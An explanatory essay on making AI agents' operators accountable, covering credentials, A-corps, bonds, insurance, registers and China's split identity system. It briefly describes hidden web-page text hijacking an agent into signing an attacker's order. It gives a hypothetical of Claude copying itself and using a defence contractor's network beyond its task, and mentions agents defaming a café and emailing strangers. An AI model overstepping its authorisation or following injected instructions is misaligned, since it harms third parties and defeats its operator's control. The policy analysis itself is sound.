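Otsuka and colleagues regard the gap about aims as the most fundamental. It matters a lot to a bank deciding whether to let an agent move money, but less for accountability. Passports are useful even though they don't reveal their holders' intentions. The café owner needs to know whom to sue over Tessa's post, and she could learn that from a reliable link to the operator even if nobody could say what Tessa was trying to do.

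### Good credentials and bad agents

A credential that makes agents look trustworthy may even attract dishonest applicants. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Dishonest sites had more to gain from a certificate, and dishonest operators might value an agent ID for the same reason. An ID that names the operator is less vulnerable to this problem than a general seal of approval, because a fraudster has to give a real name or steal one.

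Owners may lend their signing keys or have them stolen. A thief who copied the logins from Nadia's OpenClaw folder might also find a signing key there, and could then sign and publish a false accusation that leads back to her. A court might accept that her key was stolen, but she would have to explain how, and she may lack the skill or money to do so. Chan and colleagues warn about false accusations of this kind and say that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

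An attacker may not need the key. If hidden text on a web page takes control of Ruth's agent, the agent signs the attacker's order with its own key, and every check succeeds. The spending limit would still cap her loss at $25, which is a good argument for narrow permissions, since they limit the damage even when an agent is compromised.

Longer chains of agents make it harder to find the person responsible. Ruth's agent might hire a second agent to compare prices, which might use a third to place the order. Permissions should never widen from one agent to the next, so an agent allowed to spend $25 could pass on a limit of $20 but not $30. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed system that could prove which person had authorised an action by an agent three or four steps down the chain. Web Bot Auth lets one agent sign over another's signature, but this shows only that the second agent forwarded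 the request. Each agent's owner might then blame the next owner, and Ruth might never have heard of the company whose agent placed the order.

None of these proposals works on operators who do not take part. MJ Rathbun's operator took care that no model company saw all of the agent's work, and would probably not have volunteered for an ID that linked that work together. Websites also cannot treat a missing signature as proof of bad intent. Meunier and Major note that most web requests are unsigned, and that the lack of a signature does not show whether the sender is a person or a bot.

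A service can encourage enrolment by making it a condition of something the operator wants, such as a marketplace payout or a connected phone call. But strict requirements exclude honest people who lack the money or skill to meet them. *AI Identity* points out that hobbyists lack the staff that large companies have to manage credentials, so a rule that blocks every unregistered agent may favour well-funded operators over trustworthy ones.

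Requirements should depend on what the agent can do to other people. A student whose agent only reads public web pages should not need a credential. A marketplace can reasonably ask for the student's verified name before the agent sells its first file, because it has to know where to send the money anyway. Posts are the hardest case because an operator can copy an agent's text into an ordinary account by hand, and the website will receive a normal request from a person's browser.

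## Registers, legal entities and insurance for agents

Even if the café owner learned who operates Tessa Marlow, the operator might have no money to pay damages. Some proposals therefore go beyond identifying the operator. Agents could act through a company with its own assets, operators could set money aside for victims, or a public body could keep a register of agents. Several of these proposals first require deciding what counts as one agent.

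### Counting agents

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude speed up his home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT-based service and works with cheap Qwen models that examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents tell the user that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs show that something calling itself a Claude agent approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen models shut down long ago.

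The original Claude and its copies could be one agent, because they share a model and a purpose, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. Counting by model would also group thousands of strangers' assistants into one agent, while counting each running copy separately would produce agents that mostly disappear within minutes. MJ Rathbun was hard to count even without copies, because it kept its name while its model and character file changed.

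The number of agents matters little to someone who only wants to sue the operator, since the same person answers for one agent or eighteen. It does matter if the law is to penalise the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues compare punishing one agent for what another did to punishing Anna for what her twin Betty did, which will not deter Betty if she doesn't care about Anna. The law would have to group software that pursues the same goals, which they call "thick" identity.

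The paper argues that penalties for people will not be enough, because operators cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do. The law can punish both a violent employee and an employer who was at fault, and the paper proposes a similar approach for AI. Such an approach may become necessary. But in the matplotlib and iLands cases, a person or company had set the agent up and could have switched it off, so a reliable link to them would have been enough.

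### A company run by AI

The paper's solution is the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could then issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public register would list each A-corp and the keys that authorize actions on its behalf.

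Any act that carried a valid credential would count as the A-corp's own, so nobody would need to count the copies of an agent. The A-corp could not escape a contract by arguing that an agent had exceeded its authority, a defence that human employers sometimes have. If Odile Finch sold her game file through an A-corp, the receipt would carry the A-corp's number, which the buyer could look up in order to sue the A-corp.

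Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to make AIs behave better. An AI needs money for computing, whatever its goals are. A manager that gave a reckless agent access to the A-corp's funds could lose that money in a lawsuit, so it would choose and supervise its agents carefully. A-corps that did this badly would go bankrupt, leaving those that responded sensibly to fines and damages.

The iLands agents are a rough test of this idea because they also had budgets. They responded by emailing strangers, and did not have to pay for the time they wasted. A budget improves an agent's behaviour only if the people it harms can collect compensation from that budget. Even then, an A-corp that is nearly bankrupt has little to lose from a lawsuit.

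The scheme handles defamation less well than sales. An A-corp legally acts only when its credential is used, so Tessa's post would count as her A-corp's act only if she had signed it with the credential. The café owner would therefore depend on the social network to refuse unsigned posts from agents.

### The empty company

A separate legal entity, such as an A-corp, would give an injured party a defendant with a fixed name and address. The entity would still owe its debts after its operator changed the model, deleted the agent or sold the business.

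The main objection to the A-corp is that it could protect the operator. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they have put into the A-corp. They argue that this would encourage people to register, and that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented would deter nobody. Suppose the student behind Odile sells 100 bad files at $20 each. Today he owes the buyers $2,000 himself. If Odile's A-corp were the seller and he had withdrawn all but $50 from it, the buyers might have only that $50 to share.

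An owner would still be liable to the buyers for his own carelessness or fraud. Courts can also "pierce the veil" and make owners pay a company's debts, for example when they have mixed its money with their own or left it with far too little. A court might well do this to the student who emptied the account.

But courts do this reluctantly. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. Its owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable, and that raising the minimum was a job for the legislature. An operator with 88 agents could similarly put each in its own A-corp.

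The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime and to register wherever the rules are weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would have identifiable owners, and that governments could deny unregistered agents access to large markets and to computing power. This reply depends on an accurate register. It is also unclear who could see the register, because Arbel and colleagues want the public to know who owns each A-corp but also write that a shop would not ordinarily learn the owner's name without legal process.

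Lawmakers have mostly moved away from personhood for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but by 2020 Parliament saw no need for one. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws would not obviously prevent an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company, not the software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have gone further by barring AI from managing a company or owning property.

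Other American laws are closer to what Arbel and colleagues want. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise companies whose members govern them through software, but Delaware still requires a corporation's directors to be human. At Andon Market, the San Francisco shop with an AI manager, Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff. This arrangement requires no new kind of legal person, and it gives customers and employees a better defendant than an A-corp with $50.

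### What a bond would pay

A bond would ensure that some money was available to pay claims. California, for example, requires licensed building contractors to have a $25,000 bond. The contractor pays a yearly fee to a surety company, which pays valid claims up to the limit and then recovers the money from the contractor. Ramil and colleagues suggest something similar for trading agents, with collateral committed before the agent acts, because a single bad decision can empty a pool of cryptocurrency before anyone can settle a dispute.

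Lawmakers would have to decide whether to require a bond for each agent or for each operator. Suppose, using invented figures, that each bond is for $5,000 and the surety charges 3% a year, or $150. Tessa's operator runs 88 agents, the average per operator on Moltbook when its database was exposed. That operator would pay $13,200 a year if each agent needed a bond, or $150 if one bond covered them all.

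| | One bond per agent | One bond per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fee for 88 agents | $13,200 | $150 |
| Total cover | $440,000 | $5,000 |
| Tessa alone costs the café $20,000 | Café receives $5,000 | Café receives $5,000 |
| Each agent cheats a different buyer out of $500 | All 88 buyers receive $500 | Each buyer receives about $57 |

Separate bonds help when many agents each do a little harm, but they don't help the café's owner, because 87 of the bonds cover other agents. She would recover the full $20,000 only if the law let her claim on every bond that Tessa's operator had bought.

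A bond for each agent would also bring back the counting problem, because the operator could run one agent under 88 names and argue that it needed only one bond. The fee would also be disproportionate for many small agents. An iLands agent starts with computing credit worth between $3 and $10, so a $150 fee would be at least 15 times its starting credit. For agents that sell things, a better rule would be one bond per operator, with the amount rising with the operator's total sales, which the marketplace already tracks.

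### Insurance and a fund for victims

Unlike the issuer of a bond, a liability insurer usually bears the loss itself, so it has a reason to check how the customer runs the agent. It could charge less if a person approved each post. But insurance generally doesn't cover deliberate wrongdoing, so if the student knowingly cheated a buyer, the student's insurer might pay the buyer nothing.

Insurance for agents may be hard to find. American business policies often cover defamation claims, but since January 2026 insurers have had standard wording they can add to exclude harm from generative AI. If a law required insurance that few companies would sell, insurers would in effect decide who could run an agent.

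Bonds and insurance don't help if nobody can find the operator, or if the operator bought neither. In Britain, insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured and untraced drivers. Agent hosts could support a similar fund. A levy of $1 a year on each of iLands' 77,508 agents would raise enough each year to pay three claims the size of the café's.

Careful operators would pay for reckless ones, as careful drivers do. Fraud would probably be a bigger problem than on the roads, because an untraceable agent can attack a willing "victim" for almost no money. The fund would have to require proof of real losses, such as cancelled bookings, and might best start with purchases, where a payment record shows what the buyer lost.

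### Why registration would have to be compulsory

Some operators would register voluntarily, since customers and lenders prefer to deal with someone they can sue. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why this would not be enough:

- Some victims never chose to deal with the agent. The café owner could not have refused to do business with Tessa until she registered.
- A dishonest agent can present a false credential.
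- Some customers want anonymity as much as the seller does, such as buyers of illegal goods.
- Others would rather not check, because checking costs money and may lose them business.

They would therefore eventually require agents that deal with the public to be registered, and businesses to check that registration. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. A milder version would apply only in areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. It would cost hobbyists less, but it would not cover Tessa or Odile.

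Compulsory registration would be hardest on hobbyists such as Nadia. It could also make businesses overcautious. A shop that risked sharing liability might turn away every agent from a small or unfamiliar operator.

### China's split register

China has built a national system that would let agents act without revealing their operators' names to the businesses they deal with. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The paper's lead author runs a company that helped develop the system and owns part of the joint venture that operates it, and most of the other authors work for the institutions involved.

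Suppose Nadia lived in China and wanted to register Daniel. She would first prove her identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face check. The ministry would send a reference number and confirmation that she was a real person, but not her name, to the State Information Center, a government data body. She would need to prove her identity only once, however many agents she had.

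Nadia would then link Daniel to her registration. The centre would record his public key beside her reference number and issue him a credential. When a website asked for it, Daniel could prove that he was linked to a verified person, and the website would keep a record of the proof. The ministry would know Nadia's name without knowing that she ran Daniel, while the centre would know Daniel's reference number but not whose it was. The internet registry CNNIC would give Daniel a public address and hold none of the identity records.

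If Daniel defamed a city councillor, a legal authority could order the centre to hand over the reference number and then order the ministry to match it to a name. The councillor would have to persuade the authorities to do this, and Nadia would receive no notice. Under the American *Dendrite* test, the claimant can instead seek the name through her own lawsuit, but she must first try to notify the anonymous speaker.

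The split protects against businesses, hackers and a dishonest employee at either body, since half of the record is not enough to identify anyone. It offers much less protection against the state. He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical barrier stops the authorities from compelling both bodies to hand over their halves, and that no single body can audit a whole trace. The two bodies have also worked together before. In 2023 the ministry launched an identity scheme called RealDID with a blockchain network that the centre helps to run, according to Biometric Update's *China's project to verify real-name digital ID leans into national blockchain ambitions*.

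A trace can also lead to the wrong person. Someone could pay a stranger to pass the face check once and then link any number of agents to that stranger. He et al. expect a black market in such stand-ins, as happened with other real-name systems. The victim would then have a defendant who knew nothing about the agent and probably couldn't pay, and the scheme itself provides no money for compensation.

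The system would solve one problem with bonds, because all of Nadia's agents would share a reference number and the centre could tell that 88 agents had one operator without knowing who it was. The shared number would also let the centre build a profile of everything she had registered. Government agencies can also ask the centre to block an operator's credentials, and according to He and colleagues, the rules on appeals are not settled.

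### What is running in China

The ministry's identity service for people has had its own regulations since July 2025. When He and colleagues described the equivalent system for agents, it was complete and in internal testing, and a public launch was planned for the third quarter of 2026. No launch was publicly known by early December. Registration would be voluntary under current law, though a website could refuse agents without a credential.

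Other Chinese schemes are further along. In June 2026 the government published seven national standards on how agents connect, including identity codes and identity management, according to 赵's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. The standards are non-binding guidance. Agents in important industries received the first codes, about 2,000 of them, that July, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) from the business news site 每经网, which calls each code a unique, traceable "digital ID card".

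Two more schemes began in October. CAICT, a government research institute, started a trial of a network that registers agents and checks their identities, and invited companies, universities and individual developers to apply, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud launched a platform that issues agents a "digital passport". The platform uses the internet's existing address system, certificates from two authorities and a tamper-resistant log of registrations, according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). CNNIC also takes part in the split register, which has a different design. These schemes mainly help agents find and trust each other, and none is known to offer victims compensation.

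### A register of speakers

A register of agents that publish would also list the people behind them, so a government could use it to find its critics, even if it had built the register to catch fraudsters. China has already moved toward identifying the people behind human-run accounts. In 2023 its main social networks adopted rules requiring accounts with more than 500,000 or a million followers to display the real names of their owners or financial backers, Biometric Update reports.

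From 2007, South Korea had a broader rule that required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two Korean sites. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, partly because it had not meaningfully reduced illegal posts. A register of agents might deter careless operators more than the rule deterred people, who may write abuse even under their own names. But the Korean experience suggests that lawmakers should not assume a register's benefits would justify the risk of a data leak.

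American courts would probably treat selling and speaking differently. In *Watchtower Bible and Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a village's rule that people needed a permit bearing their name to promote a cause door to door. The Court indicated that the village's concern about fraud might have justified a rule limited to commercial activity and fundraising. A register of agents that sell goods or ask for money would therefore be easier to defend than one that also covered Daniel's posts about city politics. The narrower register would still cover the cases where victims most often need a refund.

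That would leave out the café owner, whose loss came from a post. A bond could help her without a government register. A social network could let operators stay anonymous if they bought a bond for any agent that writes about named people or businesses. The surety would know the operator's name and could pay the café owner after a court upheld her claim. The public and the government would see only that a bond existed. A nurse who used an agent to expose staff shortages could keep her name private for $150 a year, although a court could still order the surety to reveal it.
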